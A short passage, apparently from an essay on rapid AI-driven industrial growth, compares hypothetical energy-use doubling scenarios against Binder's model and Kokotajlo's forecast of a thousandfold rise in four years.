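These figures are calculated from assumptions and are not a forecast. The yearly case is somewhat faster than Binder's model, in which the second doubling takes 1.9 years. If every later doubling also took 1.9 years, energy use would reach 50 times its present level after 13 years and 1,000 times after 21. The four-week case is more speculative. Four weeks is within the range of 16 to 32 days given by Binder's energy calculation, but that calculation leaves out many of the machines the industry would need. The five-year development period is only an illustration.

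In the four-week case, industry would take about five months to grow from twice present energy use to the level at which waste heat becomes a serious limit. Many legislatures take longer than that to pass a law. Reaching 1,000 times present use would require most of the industry to move into space, and the table doesn't include time for the move.

Kokotajlo's forecast of a thousandfold rise in four years is faster than any case in the table. It would fit the four-week case if development took about two years instead of five. If development took more than about 11 years, an industry using ordinary equipment and doubling every year would reach 1,000 times present use first.
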